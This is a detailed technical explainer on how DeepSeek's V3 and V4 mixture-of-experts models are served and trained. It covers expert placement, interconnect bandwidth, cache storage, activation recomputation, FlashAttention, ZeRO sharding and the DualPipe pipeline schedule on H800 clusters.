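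The router does not spread tokens evenly, so every accelerator has to wait for the one with the busiest experts. DeepSeek's 144 accelerators have room for 288 routed experts. The model has 256, so the other 32 places hold extra copies of busy ones. For V4-Pro on H20s, LMSYS gained 13.5% in decode throughput by placing and copying experts according to measured traffic. *ISER-MoE* (2026) copied busy experts on the fly within a rack of GB300s and gained 1.4–1.9%. In prefill, LMSYS dropped expert parallelism and split every expert across the eight accelerators in a server. This sent more data over NVLink but gave each accelerator the same amount of work, and the first token arrived sooner.

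### How fast the links let V3 decode

Spreading the experts across accelerators eases the load on each one's memory but adds traffic between them, because most tokens now have to travel to other accelerators and back. To hide the transfer time, DeepSeek splits each batch into two micro-batches and runs the attention or expert computation for one while the other's tokens are in transit.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how fast V3 could decode this way. They assume that each accelerator holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Each token's vector of about 7,000 numbers goes to nine experts, counting the shared one. Dispatch sends it in FP8, at one byte per number, and combine returns the results in BF16, at two. Over a 50 GB/s network card, dispatch and combine together take

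(1 + 2) × 32 × 9 × 7,000 bytes ÷ 50 GB/s = 121 microseconds

The two micro-batches use the links in turn, so a layer takes 242 microseconds. The model's 61 layers take 14.8 milliseconds, which allows about 67 tokens per second for each user. In a GB200 rack, where every accelerator can send 900 GB/s, dispatch and combine take 6.7 microseconds for each micro-batch, and the limit rises to about 1,200 tokens per second.

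Both figures are best cases. They assume that:

- computation never takes longer than communication, although Zhao and colleagues note that attention usually dominates in long conversations;
- the router spreads tokens evenly;
- the links run at full speed, whereas DeepSeek counts on 40 GB/s from its network cards in practice, which would lower 67 to 54;
- messages arrive without any fixed delay.

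Delay matters most on the fast links. A delay of three microseconds per exchange would cut the 1,200 tokens per second to about 640 if it did not overlap with other work. The calculation also leaves out multi-token prediction, which would raise both ceilings.

DeepSeek's users received 20 to 22 tokens per second, a third of the lower ceiling. Larger batches explain part of the gap. With about 88 conversations per accelerator instead of 64, the formula gives 49 tokens per second, so transfers over the links take up less than half of the time per token.

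In May 2026, SemiAnalysis measured how faster links affect the serving of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with V3's architecture. NVLink joins all 72 accelerators in the GB200 system but only groups of eight in the B200 system, whose other links are 18 times slower. At 125 tokens per second per user, the GB200 system produced 4.4 times as many tokens per accelerator as the B200 system. At 25 it produced only 1.15 times as many, and at 250 it had no advantage. The 18-fold difference in bandwidth mattered less than the ceilings suggest because operators can avoid the slow links. The B200 system kept each group of experts within one server, and at the highest speeds the GB200 system also used groups of eight accelerators.

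Memory capacity can matter as much as links. The GB300 has the same memory bandwidth and links as the GB200 but 1.5 times the memory. In SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, the GB300 served V4-Pro with up to 2.8 times the GB200's throughput per accelerator. SemiAnalysis attributes this to the extra memory, which allowed larger prefill batches that kept a wider decode group busy. However, the GB300 also does FP4 arithmetic 1.5 times as fast. At peak throughput, the ratio between the two was only 1.24.

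When LMSYS spread the experts across 32 H20 accelerators instead of 16, each accelerator could serve twice as many long conversations at once. But more traffic had to cross between servers, and with 16 or 32 short conversations per accelerator, the 16-accelerator group had 3.6–20% higher throughput per accelerator.

### Keeping caches on disk

Many prompts begin with text the model has already processed, such as the earlier turns of a conversation. Loading the stored cache for that text avoids repeating the prefill. On the day for which DeepSeek published figures, its disks supplied the cache for 56% of V3 and R1's input tokens.

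For V4, DeepSeek writes all the compressed entries to disk. The sliding-window entries are harder to store because every layer has them uncompressed, which makes them about eight times as large in total. *DeepSeek-V4* gives three ways to handle them:

- **Store everything.** The model recomputes nothing, but it needs only the last 128 tokens' entries when a prompt returns, so the disks write far more than anyone reads.
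- **Store checkpoints.** The software saves the last 128 tokens' entries at regular intervals, loads the latest checkpoint and recomputes the tokens after it. A longer interval saves disk space but means more recomputation.
- **Store nothing.** The model rebuilds the window from the compressed entries and the text. Each layer's entry depends on 128 tokens in the layer below, so V4-Pro has to recompute up to 128 × 61 = 7,808 tokens.

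Even the last option recomputes less than 1% of a million-token prompt. DeepSeek chooses among the options for each deployment. DeepSeek's *open infra index* reports a peak of more than 40 GB/s per server for cache lookups in its file system. At that rate, V4-Pro's 5 GB of compressed cache for one million tokens loads in about an eighth of a second. LMSYS took 43.7 seconds to process a prompt of that length on H20s. But Zhao and colleagues warn that moving caches from a server's main memory to its accelerators can saturate a connection that also carries expert traffic.

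Coding agents, which repeatedly send a model long histories, depend even more on stored caches. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) replayed recorded coding sessions on V4-Pro, with a median input of 88,000 tokens and a median output of 413. On B300s, with 384 sessions at once, the accelerators' memory served 91% of cache lookups. On B200s, with about half as many sessions, it served 73%, and the servers' main memory served nearly another 20%. The B300 has 1.5 times the B200's memory but room for about twice as many cached tokens, because the weights take up the same space on both.

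### Hardware built for decode

For a single user, the delay of each exchange between chips can limit speed more than memory or link bandwidth does. At one byte per weight, eight B200s could read V3's active parameters more than 1,700 times per second. The fastest B200 setup in SemiAnalysis' test reached only 309 tokens per second, even with 4-bit weights and multi-token prediction. Ma and Patterson argue that decode sends small messages so often that delay outweighs link bandwidth. They propose networks with fewer hops between chips, and switches that do part of the dispatch and combine work.

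Ma and Patterson also propose hardware that would need fewer exchanges. High-bandwidth flash is built by stacking flash chips the way HBM stacks memory chips. One stack would hold 512 GB, compared with 48 GB for an HBM4 stack with the same read bandwidth. Flash wears out with repeated writing, so it could hold weights but not a cache that changes with every token. Two stacks would hold all of DeepSeek-V3, so operators would no longer have to spread its experts just to fit them in memory. But together the two stacks would read only about 3.3 TB/s, roughly as much as one H100, so a large batch would still need many accelerators. For more bandwidth, Ma and Patterson suggest placing processors directly above or below the memory. Such a stack is hard to cool, but decode does so little arithmetic per byte that a slower, cooler processor could be enough.

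## Recomputing instead of storing during training

Training a model takes far more memory than serving it. A server holds the weights and the caches, while a training run also keeps a gradient for every weight, extra numbers for the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) and the intermediate results of every layer. Developers who run short of memory can calculate some results twice, which adds arithmetic, or keep data elsewhere and fetch it when needed, which adds data traffic.

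### Sixteen bytes per parameter

Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) counts the bytes of memory needed for a training run that calculates in 16 bits but updates the weights in 32 bits.

| Stored for each parameter | Bytes | Total for 671 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
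| Weight, 16-bit | 2 | 1.3 TB |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 | 1.3 TB |
| Weight, 32-bit copy | 4 | 2.7 TB |
| Average gradient, 32-bit | 4 | 2.7 TB |
| Average squared gradient, 32-bit | 4 | 2.7 TB |
| All | 16 | 10.7 TB |

Training needs the 32-bit copy of the weights because a single update is often too small to change a weight stored in 16 bits. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still counts memory this way. A model of DeepSeek-V3's size would therefore fill the memory of 135 H800s before it processed any text.

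Activations come on top. These are the results of the forward pass, from the first layer to the last, that the backward pass needs later. If a layer computes y = Wx, and g is the gradient of y, then the gradient of W is

g xᵀ

so x has to be available when the backward pass reaches that layer. The backward pass starts from the last layer, so the first layer's results wait longest. Activations also grow with the number of tokens, which the 16 bytes per parameter do not. For GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, Rajbhandari and colleagues put the first five rows of the table at 24 GB and the activations at about 60 GB, with 32 sequences of 1,000 tokens.

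### One extra forward pass

Recomputation, also called activation checkpointing, works on groups of layers:

1. In the forward pass, the software keeps only the input to each group and discards everything else.
2. When the backward pass reaches a group, the software runs that group forward again from its stored input and this time keeps all the results.
3. It computes the group's gradients, discards the results and moves to the group before.

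Suppose a network has n layers in groups of k, and every stored result takes one unit. The peak is then

n/k + k

units, which is smallest when k = √n. With 100 layers, the software holds 10 group inputs and the results of 10 layers, so 20 units instead of 100. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost*, brought this method to deep learning and cut the memory for a 1,000-layer network from 48 GB to 7 GB. *Low-Memory Neural Network Training* (2019) traces the idea back to Griewank and Walther in 2000. In the extreme case, memory grows only with the logarithm of n, but the extra forward work then grows as n log n.

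The forward pass does two operations per weight for each token, and the backward pass does four. Running the forward pass twice raises the total from six to eight, or by a third. The gradients stay the same, so recomputation slows training without affecting model quality.

### Recomputing only the cheap part

A third more arithmetic is a high price, and most of it turned out to be unnecessary. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, worked out how many bytes of activations one layer of a language model stores:

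sbh × (34 + 5as/h)

Here s is the number of tokens in a sequence, b the number of sequences processed together, h the length of a token's vector and a the number of heads. The 34 covers the stored data that grows in proportion to the number of tokens. The feed-forward part accounts for 19, attention for 11, and normalisation, which rescales the vectors to a standard size, for 4. The second term comes from the attention scores. Each head compares every token with every other, which produces a table of s × s entries. The layer stores several versions of this table, which together take five bytes per entry.

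GPT-3 has 96 heads and vectors of 12,288 numbers, and Korthikanti and colleagues assume sequences of 2,048 tokens. The second term is then 5 × 96 × 2,048 ÷ 12,288 = 80, which brings the total to 114. One unit, sbh, is 25 MB for a single sequence.

| What the software recomputes | Units stored per layer | Stored in all 96 layers | Extra arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 114 | 275 GB | None |
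| Attention scores and what follows from them | 34 | 82 GB | 2.7% |
| Everything but each layer's input | 2 | 5 GB | About 33% |

The score tables take up 70% of the memory, but each entry takes few operations to calculate. The square-root rule matters less for language models because a layer's input takes 2 units and its contents take 114, as the last row shows. Storing the input to every layer therefore needs less memory than grouping layers together.

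Korthikanti and colleagues found that on Nvidia's A100s, recomputing whole layers made one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model take 39% longer. Recomputing only the score tables added 7%, or 4% when combined with sequence parallelism, which they introduced in the same paper. Ordinary tensor parallelism leaves 10 of the 34 units copied on every accelerator. Eight are the inputs to normalisation, attention and the feed-forward part, and two record which numbers dropout, a training technique, set to zero at random. Sequence parallelism splits these 10 units across accelerators by token, without increasing the data moved between them.

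For models of 530 billion and one trillion parameters, the recomputation overhead fell to 2%, compared with 36% when recomputing whole layers. On 2,240 A100s, the 530-billion-parameter model reached a model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) of 54.2%, up from 42.1%. MFU is the useful arithmetic done per second divided by the chip's stated peak, and recomputation does not count as useful. These measurements are from dense models with short sequences. The score tables that made the method so effective were soon no longer stored in memory at all.

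### FlashAttention

In 2022 attention software still wrote the score tables to HBM and read them back several times. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) kept them out of HBM entirely. Each of an A100's 108 processing units has 192 KB of on-chip memory. Together these memories deliver an estimated 19 TB/s, about ten times the speed of HBM. FlashAttention loads a block of queries and a block of keys and values into this memory, computes their part of the table, adds the result to the output and overwrites the block with the next one.

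The difficulty is that attention turns scores into weights by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum over the whole row, while a block contains only part of the row. FlashAttention therefore keeps the largest score so far, m, and the sum so far, ℓ, measured relative to m. Two blocks combine as

m = max(m₁, m₂)

ℓ = e^(m₁ − m) ℓ₁ + e^(m₂ − m) ℓ₂

and the software rescales the output by the same factors. After the last block the result is exact, not an approximation.

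The backward pass needs the score tables again. The software has saved only the output and the final m and ℓ for each row, and it recalculates the tables block by block on the chip. For attention in a medium-sized GPT-2 on an A100, forward and backward together, Dao and colleagues measured:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 66.6 billion | 75.2 billion |
| HBM reads and writes | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
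| Time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

FlashAttention does 13% more arithmetic than standard attention here but takes over 80% less time, because memory traffic limits the speed of both and FlashAttention moves much less data. Standard attention does fewer than 2 operations per byte moved and FlashAttention does 17, while the roofline model puts the point where arithmetic becomes the limit on an A100 above 150. Earlier forms of recomputation gave up speed to save memory, while this one improves both.

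*Code generation and runtime techniques for enabling data-efficient deep learning training* (2024) reports that Korthikanti and colleagues' selective method has a negligible effect on speed or memory when FlashAttention is in use. The remaining potential memory savings are in the 34 units, most of which come from large matrix multiplications that take a lot of compute to repeat.

### Sharding and offloading

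In basic data parallelism every accelerator keeps all 16 bytes for every parameter, and all the copies are identical. ZeRO removes the duplicates in three stages. With N accelerators:

| What the accelerators divide | Bytes per parameter on each | 7.5 billion parameters, N = 64 | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 120 GB | 1× |
| Optimiser state | 4 + 12/N | 31.4 GB | 1× |
| Optimiser state and gradients | 2 + 14/N | 16.6 GB | 1× |
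| Optimiser state, gradients and weights | 16/N | 1.9 GB | 1.5× |

Dividing the optimiser state and gradients among accelerators adds no traffic because basic data parallelism already averages gradients in two steps. Each accelerator first sums one slice of the gradients across all accelerators, and then they exchange the finished slices. Under ZeRO, each accelerator uses its slice to update the matching weights and sends out the new weights instead of the gradients, which takes the same number of bytes. If the accelerators also divide the weights, they must collect them once for the forward pass and again for the backward pass, so each training step needs three transfers instead of two. PyTorch, the most widely used training software, calls dividing all three fully sharded data parallelism.

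Dividing the 10.7 TB for a 671-billion-parameter model over 1,024 accelerators puts 10.5 GB on each. The accelerators then have to fetch all the weights, however few tokens they process. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) calls the last stage inefficient on systems with slow links or with small batches. The problem is worse for MoE models, since V3 would fetch 671 billion weights to do the arithmetic of 37 billion. In *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), Nvidia's engineers reduce this traffic by first assigning experts to accelerators, then dividing those experts' weights only among accelerators that have the same experts.

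Offloading moves data to the server's main memory, which is larger but has a slower connection to the GPU. Rajbhandari and colleagues cite an earlier system that could spend half its training time on such transfers. Current software runs most of these transfers during computation. When Nvidia offloaded part of DeepSeek-V3's activations, memory use fell from 169 to 151 GB per GPU and throughput fell by 1.6%.

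Optimiser state is easier to move off the GPU because it sits unused until the end of each training step. On GB200s, which have a fast connection to main memory, moving it there and back freed 15–20 GB per GPU and added 0.1–0.2 seconds per step. Solid-state drives can also hold activations. *Code generation and runtime techniques for enabling data-efficient deep learning training* reports that, in tests, a system called SSDTrain that uses them this way could process twice as many sequences at once with the same activation memory.

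### What DeepSeek-V3 recomputes

Nvidia's engineers also measured where V3's training memory goes. In BF16 on 256 GPUs, with the layers in four pipeline stages and the experts spread over 64 accelerators, each GPU would need 199.5 GB:

- 131.0 GB for activations
- 36.4 GB for weights and gradients
- 32.1 GB for the 32-bit weights and optimiser state

An H100 or H800 has 80 GB of memory. DeepSeek trained V3 with a different layout on more accelerators, but it also started by reducing the activations it stored. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists three kinds of activation that the software discards and recalculates: the output of every normalisation step; the expanded queries, keys and values of latent attention; and the output of the non-linear function inside each expert.

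Latent attention suits recomputation well. The compression that shrinks the cache in serving also lets training store a small set of numbers and recompute the larger set from them. By DeepSeek-V3's published dimensions, each layer compresses a token into about 2,100 numbers and expands these into about 57,000. Storing the expanded numbers in BF16 takes 115 KB per token per layer, or 29 GB for 61 layers and a sequence of 4,096 tokens. Recomputing them takes about 6.7 billion operations per token, less than 3% of the 250 billion that training already needs.

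Nvidia's measurements agree with this estimate. Recomputing the expansions saved 30.4 GB per GPU, normalisation 8.2 GB and the non-linear function 3.8 GB, and together these added less than 5% to total computation. Recomputing whole layers would add about 33%, and in an MoE model it would also repeat the dispatch and combine exchanges. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar choice by SK Telecom, which recomputed the latent-attention expansions and the feed-forward layers after preliminary tests in which full recomputation slowed training by several tens of percent.

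Some activations become unnecessary after a small change in the order of operations. A router gives each chosen expert a weight p, and the layer normally multiplies the expert's output by p. The gradient of p then depends on that output, so the software has to store it. Multiplying by p just before the expert's last matrix gives the same answer, because

p × (Wz) = W × (p × z)

The gradient of p can now use z, which the software can quickly recalculate from numbers it stores anyway. In Nvidia's V3 setup, this saved 26.3 GB per GPU with no extra computation.

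DeepSeek also saves memory by storing many activations in FP8 and both of Adam's running averages in BF16. It found no observable loss of quality from the shorter averages. The gradients and the main copy of the weights stay in 32 bits. Together with the averages and the two-byte working weights, they take 14 bytes per parameter, or 9.4 TB, compared with 12.1 TB if the averages also took 32 bits. DeepSeek keeps a separate running average of the weights in the servers' main memory to estimate how well the finished model will perform.

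### Finer choices in DeepSeek-V4

Training software usually decides for a whole module, such as an attention block, whether to store or recompute its output. For V4, DeepSeek lets developers mark individual tensors (arrays of numbers) for recomputation. The software traces backwards from each marked tensor to find the fewest operations that can recreate it, and runs them just before the backward pass needs the tensor. *DeepSeek-V4* reports no more overhead than hand-written code for the same recomputation.

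*TapeSAC* (2026) automatically chooses what to recompute, looking for the least recomputation that keeps training within a given amount of memory. It reports that large models still need recomputation even when developers use every form of parallelism. The best choice also depends on the length of the text, because attention's arithmetic grows with the square of the length. *NSP* (2026) notes that in long-context training, repeating attention therefore takes much more computation than repeating most other parts of the model.

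DeepSeek repeats some optimiser calculations in V4's training to save memory. It trains most of the weights with Muon, which keeps one running average per weight where Adam keeps two. Adam updates each weight separately, so ZeRO can split a matrix anywhere, but Muon needs the whole gradient matrix at once, so DeepSeek assigns complete matrices to accelerators. For the weights outside the experts, it limits how many accelerators share the work and pads each share to the size of the largest, which typically adds less than 10% to memory. When a run has more accelerators than that limit, the additional groups calculate the same updates again, because dividing the matrices among all of them would require more padding.

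Recomputation also made one of V4's architectural changes practical. In most language models, each layer adds its output to a single vector per token, which carries information from layer to layer. V4 carries four such vectors and mixes them at every layer. Zhu and colleagues proposed this design, called hyper-connections, but DeepSeek found that it often made training unstable. DeepSeek's version, described in *mHC* (2025), steadies training by requiring that the mixing matrix have no negative entries and that each of its rows and columns add up to 1. In tests with 27-billion-parameter models, this version scored higher than the single-vector design on all eight benchmarks. But it stores more activations and sends four times as much data between pipeline stages.

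The software discards the mixed vectors and recalculates them in blocks of layers, without repeating the attention or expert computation. With n vectors per token and L layers, the block size that needs the least memory is about

√(nL ÷ (n + 2))

which is Chen and colleagues' square root again, adjusted for what each layer stores. V4-Pro has 61 attention parts and 61 feed-forward parts, so L is 122 and the best block has about 9. For each token, the recomputed part then takes up the space of about 110 ordinary vectors instead of 732. In practice DeepSeek makes the blocks coincide with pipeline stages, because a block cannot extend over two of them. Together with faster code and more overlap, this holds the cost of the wider connections to 6.7% of the time of a pipeline stage.

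Repeating the large matrix multiplications still takes a lot of compute. *Know What You Need* (Ahmed and Oyallon, 2026) proposes recalculating only the most important components of a layer, chosen during the first forward pass. The resulting gradients closely match the exact ones, but unlike the methods above, this method changes the calculation.

### Saving memory to avoid tensor parallelism

Splitting a model over more accelerators does not always reduce the activations each one stores. With pipeline parallelism, an accelerator holds fewer layers but keeps more batches in progress. In the usual schedule with p stages, the first stage stores activations for p batches from 1/p of the layers, which takes as much memory as storing one batch's activations for the whole model. Expert parallelism spreads out the experts' weights, but each accelerator still handles about as many tokens as before.

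Tensor parallelism, combined with sequence parallelism, divides the activations among devices, so developers often use it when memory runs out. But it also puts the heaviest load on the links between devices and cuts matrices into smaller pieces that run less efficiently. If developers save memory in another way, they can use less tensor parallelism and so reduce traffic.

In Nvidia's tests with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, offloading freed enough memory for the engineers to stop splitting matrices between pairs of GPUs. Throughput rose by 15%, while memory use stayed almost the same. The engineers also spread the experts over 64 GPUs instead of 16, so dropping tensor parallelism accounts for only part of the increase.

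They also tuned V3 for two kinds of accelerator. On H100s, they split the attention matrices across two GPUs (tensor parallelism), used eight pipeline stages and recomputed four kinds of result. On GB200s, which have more than twice the memory, they used four stages, recomputed only one of the four kinds of result and didn't need tensor parallelism. Each GB200 did 2.8 times as much useful arithmetic per second as an H100, but its peak FP8 speed is 2.5 times as high, so most of the gain comes from the faster processor.

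DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s without tensor parallelism, and says its memory savings made that possible. Tensor parallelism would have slowed training more on H800s than on H100s, because the H800's NVLink is slower. DeepSeek instead did a few percent more arithmetic, which avoided traffic over NVLink. US rules had restricted the H800's NVLink speed but not its arithmetic speed.

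## Training DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800 chips

DeepSeek trained V3 on 256 servers with eight H800s each. It spread the experts of each layer over eight servers, so most tokens had to cross the network to reach their experts and again to return. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, these exchanges took about as long as the computation. DeepSeek therefore changed the router to reduce traffic between servers and wrote a training schedule that runs the exchanges during other computation.

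### The cluster and its network

The H800's NVLink can send 200 GB/s, less than half of the H100's 450, and DeepSeek gets about 160 in practice. Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek compensated by giving each server eight 400-gigabit InfiniBand cards, one per accelerator, though H100 servers usually have eight as well. Each card can send 50 GB/s, or about 40 after delays and small messages are accounted for. NVLink is therefore about four times as fast as the network on an H800, compared with nine times on an H100.

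The eight network cards in a server connect to eight separate networks, called planes. The first accelerator in every server is on the first plane, the second is on the second plane, and so on. Each plane has two layers of 64-port switches. Each lower switch connects to 32 accelerators and uses its other 32 ports to connect to the upper layer. With 64 lower and 32 upper switches, one plane can connect 2,048 accelerators, so eight planes can connect 16,384. A single network of that size would need a third layer of switches. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a three-layer network costs $7,500 per accelerator, compared with about $4,400 for their two-layer design.

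DeepSeek's cluster was too small to benefit from this saving. Zhao and colleagues say that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept it to just over two thousand GPUs. A single two-layer network can connect 2,048 GPUs, and by their estimates it costs the same per GPU as the eight planes. The planes have other advantages, such as preventing congestion on one plane from slowing down the others.

Splitting the network into eight planes did not affect V3's training speed. DeepSeek's cluster processed 272.80 billion tokens a day with eight planes and 272.52 billion when wired as a single plane, a difference that Zhao and colleagues attribute to normal fluctuation and measurement error.

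A drawback of the planes is that the first accelerator in one server cannot send data directly to the fifth accelerator in another, because they are on different planes. The data has to change planes inside a server, usually over NVLink.

### Dividing V3 among the accelerators

DeepSeek split V3's 61 layers into 16 pipeline stages of about four layers each, with 128 accelerators for each stage. Groups of 64 accelerators, in eight servers, split each layer's 256 experts, so every accelerator holds four experts per layer. The groups train on different sequences and then average their gradients. Accelerators with the same weights also split the optimiser state, which is the first stage of ZeRO and adds no traffic.

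DeepSeek did not use tensor parallelism in training, and Zhao and colleagues give the H800's limited NVLink bandwidth as the reason. The nine experts that process each token in V3 have a combined width of 18,432. At that width, the formula in *How To Scale Your Model* limits efficient tensor-parallel groups to eight H100s or three H800s in BF16. If DeepSeek had split each matrix across all eight H800s in a server, the processors would have spent much of their time waiting for data.

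### Sending each token to at most four servers

Zhao and colleagues explain the routing with an example. Eight servers hold the 256 experts of a layer, 32 on each, and sending one token's vector over the network takes time t. If the token's eight experts are all on different servers, the sender needs 8t. If some of them are on the same server, the sender can send that server a single copy, and the accelerator that receives it can forward it to the others over NVLink. The network time is then

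M × t

where M is the number of servers that the token has to reach. DeepSeek limits M to 4 by having the router choose servers before it chooses experts:

1. The router gives every expert a score for the token.
2. For each server, it adds up the two highest scores among the experts there.
3. It keeps the four servers with the highest sums.
4. It picks the eight highest-scoring experts on those four servers.

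The 8t in the example is a worst case, because eight experts picked at random from the 256 would be on 5.3 different servers on average. Sending one copy per server therefore reduces traffic by about a third, and the limit of four servers removes about a quarter of the rest.

Each accelerator sends tokens over the network only to the accelerator with the same number in the target server, so the data stays on one network plane. NVLink then carries each token to the right experts within that server. On the way back, each server adds up its own experts' results for each token and returns one vector instead of one per expert.

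With 4,096 tokens per accelerator, sending eight copies of each token would keep the network busy for about 19 milliseconds per layer, while the layer's arithmetic takes at least 5 milliseconds. Limiting the copies to four halves the network time, and also using FP8 for dispatch reduces it to about 7 milliseconds. Even with these savings, the exchanges would slow training considerably if the processors had to wait for them.

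NVLink has to forward the copies as fast as they arrive. At 160 GB/s, it is 3.2 times as fast as a network card, so an accelerator can forward 3.2 copies in the time it takes to receive one. V3 needs only two per server on average, because each token's eight experts are on four servers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* therefore concludes that V3 could send each token to as many as 13 experts (4 × 3.2 = 12.8) without increasing communication time.

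This calculation is based on link speeds, and the additional experts would still need more arithmetic. Based on V3's dimensions, five more experts per token would raise the active parameters from 37 billion to about 50 billion. But the calculation shows that the bottleneck for expert traffic was the network cards, which are as fast as those in H100 servers, and not the H800's slower NVLink.

DeepSeek has released its communication software as a library called DeepEP. With V3's training settings on H800s, *DeepEP* lists 153–158 GB/s over NVLink within a server and 50–51 GB/s over the network across 64 accelerators, the group size V3 used. With 32 accelerators, the network figure reaches 58 GB/s, which is more than a network card can send. That figure probably includes tokens that stay on the sender's own server, as *DeepEP* notes for a later version. In April 2025, engineers at Tencent improved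 the library's performance by up to 30%.

The limit of four servers rules out some combinations of experts, which could reduce the model's quality. Zhao and colleagues say that DeepSeek first used smaller models to test how each technique, including this routing, affected accuracy. DeepSeek later removed the limit in *DeepSeek-V4*.

Uneven routing also slows the exchanges. Developers usually prevent it by adding a penalty to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gives each expert a bias, which the router adds to the expert's score when choosing experts. After every training step, the bias falls by 0.001 for overloaded experts and rises by 0.001 for underused ones. The bias affects only which experts the router picks, not how much their outputs count. DeepSeek also keeps a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single sequence.

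### Hiding the exchanges with DualPipe

In both training and serving, DeepSeek's processors work on one batch while the tokens of another are in transit. The training schedule, DualPipe, pairs the forward pass of one small batch with the backward pass of another. Each accelerator works on one chunk of layers at a time, and DualPipe divides the work on each chunk into attention, dispatch, expert computation and combine.

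DualPipe also splits the backward computation in two, an idea from an earlier schedule called ZeroBubble. One part calculates the gradients that previous layers need to continue the backward pass. The other calculates the gradients of the weights, which are not needed until the end of the training step, so DualPipe can postpone this part and use it to fill gaps in the schedule.

DualPipe feeds batches into the pipeline from both ends, half at the first accelerator and half at the last, so that forward and backward work are available at the same time. Every accelerator therefore needs the weights of two stages. The first accelerator, for example, holds the first and last stages of the model.

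The table compares how long the p accelerators in a pipeline sit idle at the start and end of a training step. F is the time for a forward chunk, B for a backward chunk, W for the weight part of the backward chunk, and F&B for a forward and a backward chunk run as an overlapping pair. 1F1B ("one forward, one backward") is a standard schedule, and ZB1P is a version of ZeroBubble. The last schedule is a later simplification of DualPipe.

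| Schedule | Idle time | Copies of the weights | Activations stored | Idle time in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1F1B | (p − 1)(F + B) | 1 | p | 90 |
| ZB1P | (p − 1)(F + B − 2W) | 1 | p | 60 |
| DualPipe | (p/2 − 1)(F&B + B − 3W) | 2 | p + 1 | 24.5 |
| Cut-in-half | ((p − 1)/2)(F&B + B − 3W) | 1 | p + ½ | 26.3 |

The example uses V3's 16 accelerators per pipeline and counts the forward computation of a chunk as one unit of time. The backward computation takes two units, one of them for the weights. The exchanges take 1.5 units in each pass, so communication and computation each total 3 units. The forward chunk takes 2.5 units and the backward chunk 3.5 when they run separately, for a total of 6. Running them as a pair with all communication hidden behind computation takes 3 units.

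Most of DualPipe's advantage in this example comes from hiding communication. Without communication, the idle times would be 45 units for 1F1B, 15 for ZB1P and 14 for DualPipe. The idle time does not grow with the number of batches passing through the pipeline, so it matters less in a long training step. V3's steps were long, with 15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens each for most of training.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that the second copy of the weights adds little memory because DeepSeek spreads the experts over 64 accelerators. One accelerator's share of a stage is about 1.6 billion parameters, based on V3's published dimensions. A second copy takes about 3 GB in BF16, plus 6.5 GB if it has its own 32-bit gradients. The total with gradients is about an eighth of the H800's memory.

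Qi, Wan and colleagues (2025) later showed in *DualPipe could be better without the Dual* that the second copy is unnecessary, because the two halves of a DualPipe pipeline mirror each other. With eight accelerators, for example, the first and last hold the same two stages and follow the same timetable. Their "cut-in-half" schedule keeps only one of the mirrored halves. To use all the accelerators again, it divides the model into twice as many stages with half as many layers each.

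Batches then pass through the accelerators in one direction and back, which doubles the traffic between pipeline stages. The extra traffic adds little time, because sending 4,096 token vectors to the next stage in BF16 takes about 1.2 milliseconds, while the expert exchanges for four layers take about 28 milliseconds in the forward pass alone. DeepSeek added the schedule to its software as DualPipeV, and the University of Washington's *Introducing Piper* (2026) uses it as an example of the scheduling that MoE training needs.

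Qi and colleagues also show that pairing the chunks causes some of the remaining idle time. If a model does not need expert parallelism, the software can schedule the forward and backward chunks separately and remove the idle time altogether. DeepSeek accepted some idle time to hide the exchanges.

It is harder to tell how completely DualPipe hides these exchanges in real training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes the overlap as nearly full. DeepSeek's *profile data* gives detailed timings of a paired forward and backward chunk with four MoE layers, but only for perfectly even routing and without the traffic between pipeline stages. Uneven routing in real training would make some exchanges longer.

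### Processor units used for communication

Hiding the exchanges also uses part of the processor. An H800 has 132 processing units, and DeepSeek set aside 20 of them, or 15%, for communication during training, which left their matrix-multiplication hardware unused. These units pass data between the network and NVLink, copy it into and out of buffers, convert number formats and add up the experts' results.

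DeepSeek took several steps to limit communication to 20 units. It divided them into ten channels and let the software shift capacity between sending, forwarding and receiving as the workload changed. It also wrote some of the code in PTX, Nvidia's low-level instruction language, and tuned the transfer size. This reduced the communication code's use of the chip's shared cache, so it interfered less with computation on the other units.

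Zhao and colleagues recommend that chipmakers add a separate processor for this work and connect accelerators to NVLink and the network through a single interface. Better software has since solved much of the problem on existing chips. For training like V3's, the second version of DeepEP needs 4 to 6 processing units instead of the 24 used by the first, and DeepSeek reports the same or better performance. With 6 units, communication takes up less than 5% of the processor. Better software could therefore have avoided most of what V3 gave up on the H800, but DeepSeek did not have it when it trained the model.

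### Training speed and cost

Zhao and colleagues report how long each part of a training step took on the 2,048 H800s:

| Part of the step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Paired forward and backward chunks | 13.95 |
| Forward chunks on their own | 1.13 |
| Backward, gradients for earlier layers | 1.99 |
| Backward, gradients of the weights | 0.48 |
| Idle | 2.06 |
| Optimiser | 0.29 |
| Whole step | 19.93 |

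The accelerators were idle for about 10% of the time. The paired chunks, in which communication overlapped with computation, took up 70%, or about 14 seconds. If communication took as long as computation and none of it overlapped, these chunks would take about 28 seconds and the whole step about 34 seconds, which is 70% longer. This estimate is rough because DeepSeek gives the ratio of computation to communication only as approximately 1:1.

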